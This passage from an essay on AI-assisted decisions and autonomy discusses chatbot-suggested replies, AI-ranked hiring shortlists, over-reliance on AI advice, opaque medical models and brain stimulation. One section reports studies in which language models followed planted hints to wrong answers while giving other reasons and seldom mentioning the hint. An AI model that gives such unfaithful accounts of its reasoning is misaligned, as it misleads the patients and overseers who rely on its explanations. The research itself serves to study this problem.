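Whether Ines's device is an agent doesn't determine whose statement a sentence is. Before his implant, Harrell spoke partly through people who had learned to understand him. An interpreter like this is certainly a separate agent, but a request she passes on accurately still belongs to the person who made it, and if she guesses wrong, he can reject the guess. The same goes for Ines's device.

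## Approving what an AI proposes: chatbot-written replies and ranked shortlists

A speech implant like Harrell's starts from words its user is trying to say, but other systems write the words first and leave the person to approve them. Brad Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a brain implant from the company Neuralink. The implant detects how he wants to move, so he can steer a cursor and type on a virtual keyboard. To answer people faster, he also uses an app that listens to the conversation and offers him replies. Smith describes the app in Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*. It combines the chatbot Grok 3 with an AI clone of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith says it isn't perfect but "keeps me in the conversation".

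In a hypothetical second case, Hanna recruits nurses for a hospital. Two hundred people apply for a post, an AI system ranks them and proposes ten for interview, and Hanna clicks "approve".

### Four acts that pass for approval

Smith and Hanna could each approve a proposal in at least four ways. The app Smith describes gives him a menu, so the other entries in his column are invented.

| Act | Smith | Hanna |
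|---|---|---|
| Commissioning a proposal | Asks for a joke that turns down Saturday's invitation | Tells the system to find nurses who have worked nights and trained students |
| Choosing from a menu | Picks one of four replies on the screen | Picks ten names from the twenty that the system puts forward |
| Accepting after examination | Reads a reply, checks that it is true and kind, and sends it | Reads the ten files and some that the system ranked lower, then approves |
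| Letting a default stand | Lets the app speak its top reply unless he stops it | Lets the top ten go through unless she objects |

Smith already has his reasons for declining when he asks the chatbot for a joke. He wants to decline and is content to be moved by that wish, so his refusal counts as autonomous on the hierarchical endorsement account. The refusal also responds to his reasons, because he would have asked for a different reply if he had been free on Saturday. The difficulty arises when the instructions leave something open. If Hanna asks only for "good team players", the system determines who counts as one.

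It is harder to judge whose decision it is when Smith picks from a menu of four replies. He may wholeheartedly endorse the reply he picks, but only as the best of the four. He responds to reasons for preferring one reply to another, and he can respond to a reason against all four only if he can refuse them. He can do that by typing his own answer, though the conversation may have moved on by the time he finishes.

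If Hanna examines the list before accepting it, and would have rejected a poor one, the decision has a good claim to be hers on both the endorsement and reasons-responsiveness accounts. Reasons-responsiveness is the more useful test because a person can feel equally satisfied after reading ten files and after glancing at ten names, which makes the two cases hard to distinguish by endorsement.

If Hanna lets the default stand without opening the list, she has no attitude towards it that could count as an endorsement. She has no wish to change the list, but that doesn't meet even Frankfurt's satisfaction test, because she hasn't considered the matter. Nothing in the applicants' files could have changed what she did, either.

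Hanna might reply that she chose the arrangement. Perhaps she compared the system's shortlists with her own for a year, found them as good, and would go back to reading files if they got worse. The policy of relying on the system is then hers, and it responds to reasons about the system's reliability. This week's shortlist is her decision in roughly the sense that a standing-order payment is. That may be enough for a gas bill, but it is a weak basis for telling a rejected applicant that she considered him.

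### Speechwriters and other borrowed words

Politicians deliver speeches that their staff wrote, and nobody thinks the speechwriter made the promises in them. Managers sign letters that assistants drafted. The words become the politician's or manager's own because that person adopts them and is prepared to stand by them. By this standard, if Smith passed on the idea about the carrots, he made the suggestion, even though the wit came from elsewhere.

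*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found in two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, that people who had AI write personal texts for them did not consider themselves the owners or authors, yet did not publicly name the AI as the author. They were more likely to credit a ghostwriter with ownership if they believed it was human. So a person who uses an AI's words has less competition for ownership of them than a politician who uses a human ghostwriter's. But even when no one else has a claim to a text, it may express little of the person who signs it.

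The analogy also depends on how speechwriters work. A good speechwriter knows the politician's views and follows instructions, and the politician corrects the draft heavily. Someone who taps one of four replies in two seconds has neither given instructions nor examined the wording carefully, so the analogy gives much less reason to call the choice his own.

Chatbot-written replies also have a drawback in conversation, where friends treat a reply as evidence of what someone thinks. Suppose a friend asks Smith whether he misses his old job, and the app offers three cheerful answers. Smith picks the least cheerful. His reply reflects the options the app offered more than what he thinks. That doesn't make the reply someone else's, and the friend still learns more from it than from silence.

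Whether people feel that the words are their own is a separate question. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with an AI "coach" called Emma. The AI offered one sentence at a time, and only on request. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since people may feel more ownership of an email than of a proposal, with or without AI help.

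For half the participants, Zhang and colleagues based the AI's suggestions on a sample of the person's earlier writing. This raised felt ownership by about 0.43 points, but these participants also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Effort seems to affect felt ownership too. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. A longer prompt usually leaves less for the AI to decide, so in that case the feeling reflects a real contribution. A sentence in a familiar style, or a reply in one's own cloned voice, could produce the same feeling without that contribution.

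### Who set the options, the order and the question

The main argument against saying the person owns the decision is that the AI has done much of the deciding before the person approves anything. It picked the ten names and put one of them at the top. It may also have determined which question gets answered. Hanna wants to know who would be good on a particular ward at three in the morning, but the list ranks people by how well they match a profile.

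For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, and one called herself "the deciding factor". Surati and colleagues nevertheless call AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions. It had written job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics for the recruiters, and had summarised the interviews. One recruiter described a system that looks for patterns among the people the company has been talking to, builds an ideal profile from them, and produces a job description and an interview plan. Another said people very rarely checked a summary against the transcript.

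One recruiter moves the applicants that an AI agent has approved to the next stage "almost blindly". She still feels in control because "I am still the responsible one" and because the agent does what she tells it. Her first reason shows that she will take the blame if a hire goes badly, but not that her judgement selected anyone. Her second reason is better because she did commission the agent's work, but how well it supports her feeling of control depends on how much of the selection her instructions determined.

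Interviews can show that AI had the opportunity to influence these decisions, but not how much it did. Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured that influence experimentally in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs from the résumés of equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, with recommendations from simulated AI systems with varying degrees of racial bias. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants with a biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

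Few of those participants could have used the files to justify the pattern in their choices, because the files were equally good. For the same reason, the 90% figure is a poor guide to choices between less evenly matched candidates. Someone who uses a recommendation to break a tie might still overrule it if the other applicant were plainly better. Surati and colleagues also point out that the participants were not human resources professionals. Evidence from a real recruitment platform suggests that the person's own work makes a difference. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and the lists were fairer still when people deliberated more.

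A defender of ownership can answer that human advisers also choose the options. Officials decide which three policies to put before a minister, and she reads them in the order they chose. People still regard the decision as hers, partly because she can send the paper back and ask for a fourth. Hanna has a similar power if she can search the 190 applications left off the shortlist and change the criteria, but not if the software shows her only ten names and a button. If she can look further but never has, it is hard to know whether she would notice a reason to do so.

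### Control without authorship

Someone can control a decision without being its author, if the outcome depends on her judgement but the proposal and the reasons for it came from elsewhere. An American president, for example, can veto a bill he didn't write. Hanna is also in this position when she reads all ten files carefully and would strike out anyone unsuitable. The shortlist depends on her judgement, but it reflects the system's criteria for a good nurse.

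A person can also have authorship without control. If Hanna writes detailed criteria and never looks at the results, she is the author of the rule but doesn't control how the system applies it to a nurse whose experience doesn't fit the usual categories. So a person who moves from commissioning to examining may gain control but lose authorship. Control is enough when the proposal is a remark about carrots. Authorship matters more when the proposal carries a view about what is worth wanting, as the suggestions from Owen's assistant did, because vetoing each one would have left the assistant's standards in place.

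*From delegation to moral abdication*, as summarised by Mühlhoff (2026) in *New open-access article*, classifies uses of language models by how much judgement the user delegates to the model and how much epistemic control the user keeps, including control over the knowledge on which the decision rests. Mühlhoff treats prompts as "delegation artifacts" that reveal how people and systems have divided the work. Hanna might ask for every applicant with an intensive care certificate, or for the ten best applicants. She could get ten names either way, but in the second case she has delegated the judgement as well as the search.

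Mühlhoff applies the classification to automated grading in schools and to the termination of contracts in public administration, and argues that the interface and the institution can hide how much judgement people have handed over. Mühlhoff's central claim is that using a language model is defensible only as tool use, which requires users to keep epistemic control and independent judgement, and to be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication".

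On this view a veto isn't enough, because a person can press "reject" without any grounds. That seems right for Hanna, whose decisions affect people who are entitled to reasons, but it would be excessive for Smith, who doesn't need independent grounds for a joke about a horse. The standard also doesn't specify whether a person must understand the AI's reasons or only have good reasons of her own.

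### How readily people accept wrong answers

If Hanna approves nearly everything, she may be checking the proposals and finding them good, or she may barely be looking at them. Experiments can distinguish the two by making some proposals wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 1,372 people. They used puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

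In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the answers right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was accurate and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% against 65%, though about half of its answers were wrong.

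Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about it. The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. Following bad advice also doesn't prove that someone has stopped thinking, since she may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

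Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, raise the further difficulty that following AI advice is usually rational. They therefore asked participants about small visual details in films, which their AI model almost always got wrong. They also let participants decline to answer, an option that Shaw and Nave did not study. The five experiments had 3,132 participants. In the first, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In an experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

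These participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so trusting it wasn't foolish. They also almost stopped saying "I don't know", which is more telling. In the last experiment, the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not. When no money was at stake, people declined 35% of questions without the advice and 1% with it. Smith's app may have a similar effect if it always suggests a reply, because a menu of fluent replies makes it harder to notice when a person has no view or would prefer to keep quiet.

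### The approval gap

A high approval rate shows little by itself, because a careful reviewer of an excellent system would also approve nearly everything. It is more informative to compare how often a reviewer accepts proposals she would endorse on reflection with how often she accepts proposals she wouldn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees 1,000 proposals and would endorse 900 of them. If she accepts 98% of those 900 and 90% of the other 100, she approves 972 in total, including 90 that she wouldn't endorse on reflection.

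| | Would endorse on reflection | Would not endorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 882 | 90 | 972 |
| Rejected | 18 | 10 | 28 |

The difference between the two rates, her approval gap, is 8 percentage points. It measures how much her approval reflects her judgement. Someone who accepts everything has a gap of zero (100 minus 100), and so does someone who tosses a coin (50 minus 50). A reviewer who always did what she would endorse on reflection would have a gap of 100. A reviewer would have a gap of 8 if she judged 8 proposals in every 100 perfectly and accepted about 98% of the other 92 regardless of their content.

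Her review even does slight harm by one measure. Her decisions match her reflective judgement in 892 cases, the 882 proposals she rightly accepted and the 10 she rightly rejected. If she had accepted everything unread, they would have matched in 900. The review could still be worthwhile if the 10 proposals she stopped were dangerous and the 18 she wrongly rejected were trivial, so the gap has to be weighed with the stakes.

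Shaw and Nave's results allow a similar calculation if right answers stand in for proposals people would endorse and wrong answers for those they would not. This substitution is reasonable for puzzles, because most people accept the solution once they see it. It would not work for jokes or shortlists, which have no correct answer. The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

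| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds a puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

With 30 seconds for each puzzle, people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, although the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance. A system that works faster than people can follow would make this problem much worse. People did better in the last row, where they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They followed right advice 34.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but still accepted more than half of the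 wrong advice.

A small gap doesn't always mean that a person has given up control. Hanna may have tested the system thoroughly and decided that reading every file is a waste of her time. She then used her judgement when she decided to rely on the system, and the gap correctly shows that she uses little of it in each approval. The gap also doesn't account for candidates the system never proposed. And its standard is her reflective judgement, which is a problem if she has come to want what the system ranks highly after months of reading its rankings.

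To estimate her gap, the hospital could give her a random sample of old applications without the rankings, allow her plenty of time, and compare her answers with what she approved. The sample would need to include enough applicants she would turn down, because a handful would give only a rough estimate.

Feedback may do more than rewards to make people follow good AI advice more often than bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told some AI advisers to argue for the right answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable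 one 21%. When they didn't, the unreliable AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, so they had not learned which to trust. People also didn't start out wary of AI. In the last experiment, which gave feedback, they relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human ones 65%.

Hanna gets only half of this feedback from her work. She learns how the nurses she hired turn out, but she never hears about the good nurse the system ranked forty-first. If she interviewed a few randomly chosen applicants who missed the shortlist each year, she would start to learn whether the shortlists she approves leave out good nurses.

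## Following a recommendation nobody can explain

Hanna could open the applicants' files and judge the shortlist for herself, but some AI recommendations leave a person with much less to check. In a hypothetical case, Marek, a 64-year-old piano tuner, has a tumour near his right shoulder and can have either an operation or radiotherapy. His hospital uses a model trained on the records of many thousands of patients, and in trials its advice led to better results than the specialists' own. It recommends the operation. The model is opaque, meaning that its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. His doctor, Dr Osei, can tell him how well it has done in the past, but not why it recommended the operation for him. Marek accepts the recommendation.

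### The understanding condition

Long before hospitals had such models, philosophers of medicine were asking what a patient must understand to give consent. Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) gave what became the standard answer, which treats informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when he intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. He must understand both that he is authorising something and what he is authorising.

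A patient who authorises a treatment takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of the same book, contrasts this with merely submitting to a doctor's orders, which it compares to a child submitting to a punishment at school. The source of the proposal makes no difference, so Marek can consent to a plan that began in an opaque model.

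He doesn't need to understand everything about it either. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, limit the requirement to material risks and benefits, the ones a reasonable patient needs to know to choose among the alternatives. But if he knows less than that, he may not have authorised everything he thinks he has. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, discuss a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. The patient may have autonomously authorised his doctor to proceed, because he trusts her, but not the procedure itself. Marek would be in the same position if he said "do whatever the computer says" and never asked what the operation involved.

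Some philosophers think consent requires less understanding. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) distinguishes understanding a basic description of what will happen from understanding its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Faden and Beauchamp require both. Gopal Sreenivasan requires only the first, as long as the doctor has taken reasonable steps to explain the rest. This may be enough to give a surgeon permission to operate, but a patient's decision can limit what doctors may do even when it isn't autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His refusal isn't autonomous, but doctors still may not restrain him and operate.

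### Options, consequences, reasons and reliability

Marek might understand, or fail to understand, four different things.

| What he might understand | In Marek's case |
|---|---|
| The options | What the operation and the radiotherapy each involve |
| Their consequences | His chances of survival and of lasting weakness in his arm |
| The reasons for the recommendation | Which facts about him led the model to prefer the operation |
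| The reliability of its source | How patients like him have done on the model's advice |

Faden and Beauchamp's condition covers the options and their consequences, which Marek needs to know to compare the treatments with what he wants from his life. Beauchamp and Faden also list understanding the recommendation among the elements of consent, but a patient can understand that his doctor recommends surgery without knowing what persuaded her. None of the positions Dougherty describes requires the patient to know this.

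The model's reliability matters because Marek isn't weighing the medical evidence himself, and its record is his main reason for choosing the operation. As with Hanna's reliance on her ranking system, his trust responds to reasons if he would withdraw it on learning that the model did badly with patients his age. He needs to know its record for people like him, because a model may be right for 94 patients in 100 when hardly any of those patients had tumours near the shoulder.

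Dougherty's account gives the doctor a matching duty. In one example, a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the patient, who is unwilling to accept that, signs the form. The physician can't appeal to the signature, because he obtained it by failing to inform the patient. Likewise, if Dr Osei hid the model's poor record with shoulder tumours, and Marek would have declined had he known, Marek's signature wouldn't justify the operation.

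A person can be fully justified in accepting a result without understanding the reasons for it. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so someone who can't follow the proof can still be sure that the theorem is true.

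Marek's position differs in two ways. Lean checks every step of the proof itself, while the model's record gives him only a probability based on other patients. The right treatment for Marek also depends partly on how he wants to live, whereas the theorem is true regardless of what anyone wants.

### What opacity can hide

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that an opaque system can undermine autonomy even if it is accurate, fair and open to challenge. Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. Grasping a cause means knowing how the outcome would change if the cause were different.

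Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1, which selects candidates for government jobs from a questionnaire. It chooses better than any team of humans, rejected applicants can ask for another review, and the public trusts it. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job therefore can't tell whether to work for higher grades or go on an exchange programme, or whether she should have kept her role in the student union instead of taking extra mathematics. Even if GOV-1 treats every applicant fairly, its decision will shape her life and she can't plan for it.

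This argument doesn't apply directly to advice. GOV-1 decides who gets the job, while Marek can have radiotherapy whatever the model recommends. Still, without an explanation, he might miss a way to improve his options. Suppose the model recommends the operation because he smokes, which makes radiotherapy less likely to work. If he knew this, he might give up smoking and choose the treatment that would spare his arm. Or the recommendation might depend on an error in his records that he would notice at once.

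To find this out, Marek doesn't need a full account of how the model works. People know that turning a knob makes the sound louder without understanding the circuit. Vaassen suggests that developers can vary a system's inputs and record how its outputs change, without examining its internal workings. A single suggested change may not be enough, because a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes knowing which facts support a model's present answer from knowing which realistic change would make a different answer more appropriate. A model may be good at providing one and bad at the other. The second is more useful to Marek because it shows him what he could do.

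*Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that the lack of an explanation is sometimes justified. It may well be justified in Marek's case. If the only models that doctors could understand were much less accurate, he might reasonably prefer the opaque one.

### Trusting a surgeon and trusting a model

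The main reply to worries about opacity is that people also defer to human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Vaassen cites Zerilli and colleagues, who point out that we rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work, and London, who notes that common medical treatments often work in ways that neither patients nor researchers fully understand. Beauchamp and Childress regard choosing to follow medical authority as a prime example of how autonomy and authority can be compatible. If Marek may trust a surgeon who recommends an operation based on thirty years of experience, it seems he may also trust a model with a better record.

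One difference is that a surgeon can answer for her advice. Marek can ask her why she gave it, object to her reasons, and blame her if she was careless. Her answer also commits her. If she says his age settles the matter, she will have to explain why she advised another man of 64 differently. The model can't answer for its advice, but Dr Osei can answer for relying on it. She can explain how the hospital tested it, which patients it suits and when she would overrule it. If the hospital doesn't allow her to overrule it, nobody Marek can talk to is able to answer for the advice.

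Many AI models can also produce reasons on request. But *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's answer can be correct and complete even if its stated reasoning did not cause it. To find out whether the reasoning caused the answer, researchers have to change something and see what happens.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

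*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Blanking out the material behind a single step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller or older models, using 150 questions. The models named the clinical concepts behind each answer, and removing a named concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

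These figures don't show that the models made up the rest of their reasons. A doctor who recognises a disease from five signs would usually make the same diagnosis if one were hidden, even though all five had influenced her. This could also explain why removing a concept changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%), since several signs tend to support the same answer in a clear case. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts and justified them afterwards, but their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

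Experiments with hints provide clearer evidence. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it between 74% and 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and counted only cases in which a hint changed the answer. Individual models acknowledged the hint in about 40% to 90% of those cases. They did so far more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering (about 87.5%) than in the answer itself (about 28.6%), the part a patient would normally read.

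A note in Marek's file could act as such a hint. If an earlier doctor had written that she favoured surgery, a model might repeat her opinion but cite the size of the tumour as the reason. Marek would wrongly think that two advisers had independently recommended surgery.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a model's account may leave out an influence because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. This distinction makes little difference to Marek if the missing influence is the one that decided the outcome. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems may do better. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Vaassen mentions hiring committees whose implicit bias leads them to unintentionally mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names.

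A model's stated reasons can still be useful if Marek and Dr Osei treat them as claims about his tumour. If the stated reason is that the tumour is pressing on a nerve, Dr Osei can check the scan. If the scan shows that it is, and that is a good reason to operate, then Marek has a good reason to have the operation, whether or not it affected the model's recommendation.

### A second opinion

A second opinion adds less when the two advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers each choose the better of two treatments 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 81 cases out of 100 and both wrong in 1, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. If the second adviser is a copy of the first, that figure stays at 90%.

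Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, while the overlap between the concepts they cited averaged under 9%. They conclude that such agreement doesn't necessarily corroborate an answer. But when they asked one model the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so the low overlap between models is weak evidence that they reached their answers in different ways.

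Marek would benefit more from knowing whether both models learned from the same records and read the same scan. A surgeon who examines him before seeing the recommendation may be less accurate than a second model, but she is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake. An opaque model is no worse than a human expert in this respect, as long as the hospital lets people check the model's advice independently.

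### Whose values the recommendation reflects

A surgeon who has talked to Marek knows that he tunes pianos. The model's developers trained it to recommend the treatment that gives a patient the better chance of surviving five years. The table gives invented forecasts for patients like Marek.

| | Operation | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after five years | 88 in 100 | 84 in 100 |
| Lasting weakness in the arm | 30 in 100 | 10 in 100 |

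Out of 100 patients, the operation keeps 4 more alive at five years than radiotherapy does, but leaves 20 more with a weak arm. If these are the only outcomes that matter, the operation is better for someone who thinks a weak arm is less than one-fifth as bad as dying within five years (4 divided by 20). Radiotherapy is better for someone who thinks it is worse than that. A retired lawyer and a working piano tuner might reasonably choose differently even with the same forecasts.

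The model could be right about every number in the table and still recommend the wrong treatment for Marek. Its developers trained it only on survival, so its recommendation doesn't account for a weak arm. He can leave calculating the 88 to the model, but he needs to know what it was trained to optimize. If he asks for its forecasts instead of a recommendation, he can apply his own values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises the possibility that algorithms will predict which treatments patients will later be glad they had. These predictions would be useful because people often misjudge how well they will adapt. But Marek might be glad of the operation in five years partly because he had stopped caring about his work, and he may not want that to happen. As with Owen, later approval doesn't show that he would have chosen the change.

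### Deferring on moral questions

Marek also looks after his wife, who has dementia. If he has the operation, she will have to spend two months in a care home. He asks an AI assistant whether choosing the operation would be selfish. Philosophers disagree about moral deference, which is accepting a moral view because someone else holds it.

In 2009 Alison Hills described a woman whose only reason for believing that eating meat is wrong is that a trustworthy friend says so. Hills allows that the woman may know it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding because she can't explain why it is wrong or apply the reason to new cases. On this view, a good person needs to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. David Enoch replied in 2014 that if a friend judges such matters more reliably than we do, ignoring her puts other people at greater risk of being wronged. Paulina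 Sliwa has pointed out that people often ask for moral advice properly, for example when they fear, as Marek has reason to, that self-interest is affecting their judgement.

Enoch's argument requires evidence that the adviser is more reliable. The hospital can get this evidence for treatments by counting how many patients survive. But nobody can count an assistant's correct moral answers without first making moral judgements about the cases. Marek could check its answers to questions he feels sure about, but that would give him little reason to rely on its unexplained verdict about a hard question.

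So when the advice is moral, he needs the assistant's reasons more than its verdict. It might say that his wife will need him for years, so protecting his health protects her too. He can judge whether that is true and how much it matters. If the argument convinces him, his decision rests on a reason he understands, even if the assistant arrived at its answer another way.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

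*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people prefer advisers who share their reasons. The researchers asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a standard questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. One was a choice between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The table shows their replies to someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose each type of adviser across all the dilemmas.

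| What matches the person's values | Advice | Reason given | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the adviser that gave matching advice for the wrong reasons about as often as the one whose advice and reasons both matched, and the small difference could be due to chance. So participants didn't seem to mind the wrong reasons when the advice fitted their values. The most popular adviser argued against the option the person favoured but appealed to that person's own values. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them alternatives.

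This preference disappeared when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks without seeing what they would recommend. Participants could also turn down all three advisers, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message, and 38% about who should act for them. People whose values leaned more strongly in one direction were less willing to accept a draft. The third of participants with the strongest preferences refused in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

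The choices were hypothetical, and none concerned medical treatment. The "matching" decision was the one the participants' questionnaire scores supported, and Park and colleagues didn't treat it as a prediction of what they would actually do. Some participants may have chosen the third adviser because it recommended what they already wanted to do.

An adviser's reasons matter more when a person relies on the adviser repeatedly. Suppose the hospital's model had recommended radiotherapy because it was cheaper, and Marek had wanted radiotherapy to protect his arm. He would have got the treatment that suited him. But if the tumour returned and the cheaper treatment was now the one likely to damage his arm, the model would recommend that treatment, and nothing in its first recommendation would have warned him.

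## Brain stimulation and the objection that the new self is not authentic

The hospital's model influenced Marek by giving him advice he could have rejected, whereas a brain stimulator can influence a decision by changing a person's mood, desires or judgement. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes far inside the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. In a small number of patients it also changes tastes or character, which raises the question of whether their later choices are authentic, meaning true to who they are.

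### Two patients

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic from brain stimulation three years after he began it. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the competence to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

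The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent with the stimulation off, and in that state he chose the ward. They followed his wishes, and he entered the ward under a legal committal.

The second patient had a happier outcome. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 59-year-old man, referred to as Mr. B, who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) for 46 years. His stimulator acted on the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

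Mr. B had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to the same Dutch songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without tiring of them. While he listened, he walked up and down the room feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever his stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash without realising it and went back to his old favourites.

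Because the old taste returned immediately, Mantione and colleagues think that stimulation directly caused the new one. They reject the idea that listening to Cash had become another compulsion, since Mr. B felt no anxiety beforehand and no discomfort when he couldn't listen. They also suggest that the music may have appealed to him because it suited his new confidence. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the difference matters because many people come to like new music when their lives improve, and few would call that taste foreign to them.

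### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Both men had open-loop stimulators. A doctor sets the pattern of pulses, which stays the same until the next appointment. *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation* (Zawadzki, 2021) explains that a closed-loop stimulator uses an algorithm to classify brain activity as healthy or adverse and adjust the current in real time. In epilepsy, for example, the stimulator can detect the early signs of a seizure and apply current to prevent it. In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Medtronic closed-loop stimulator for Parkinson's disease. Closed-loop treatment of psychiatric disorders remains largely experimental.

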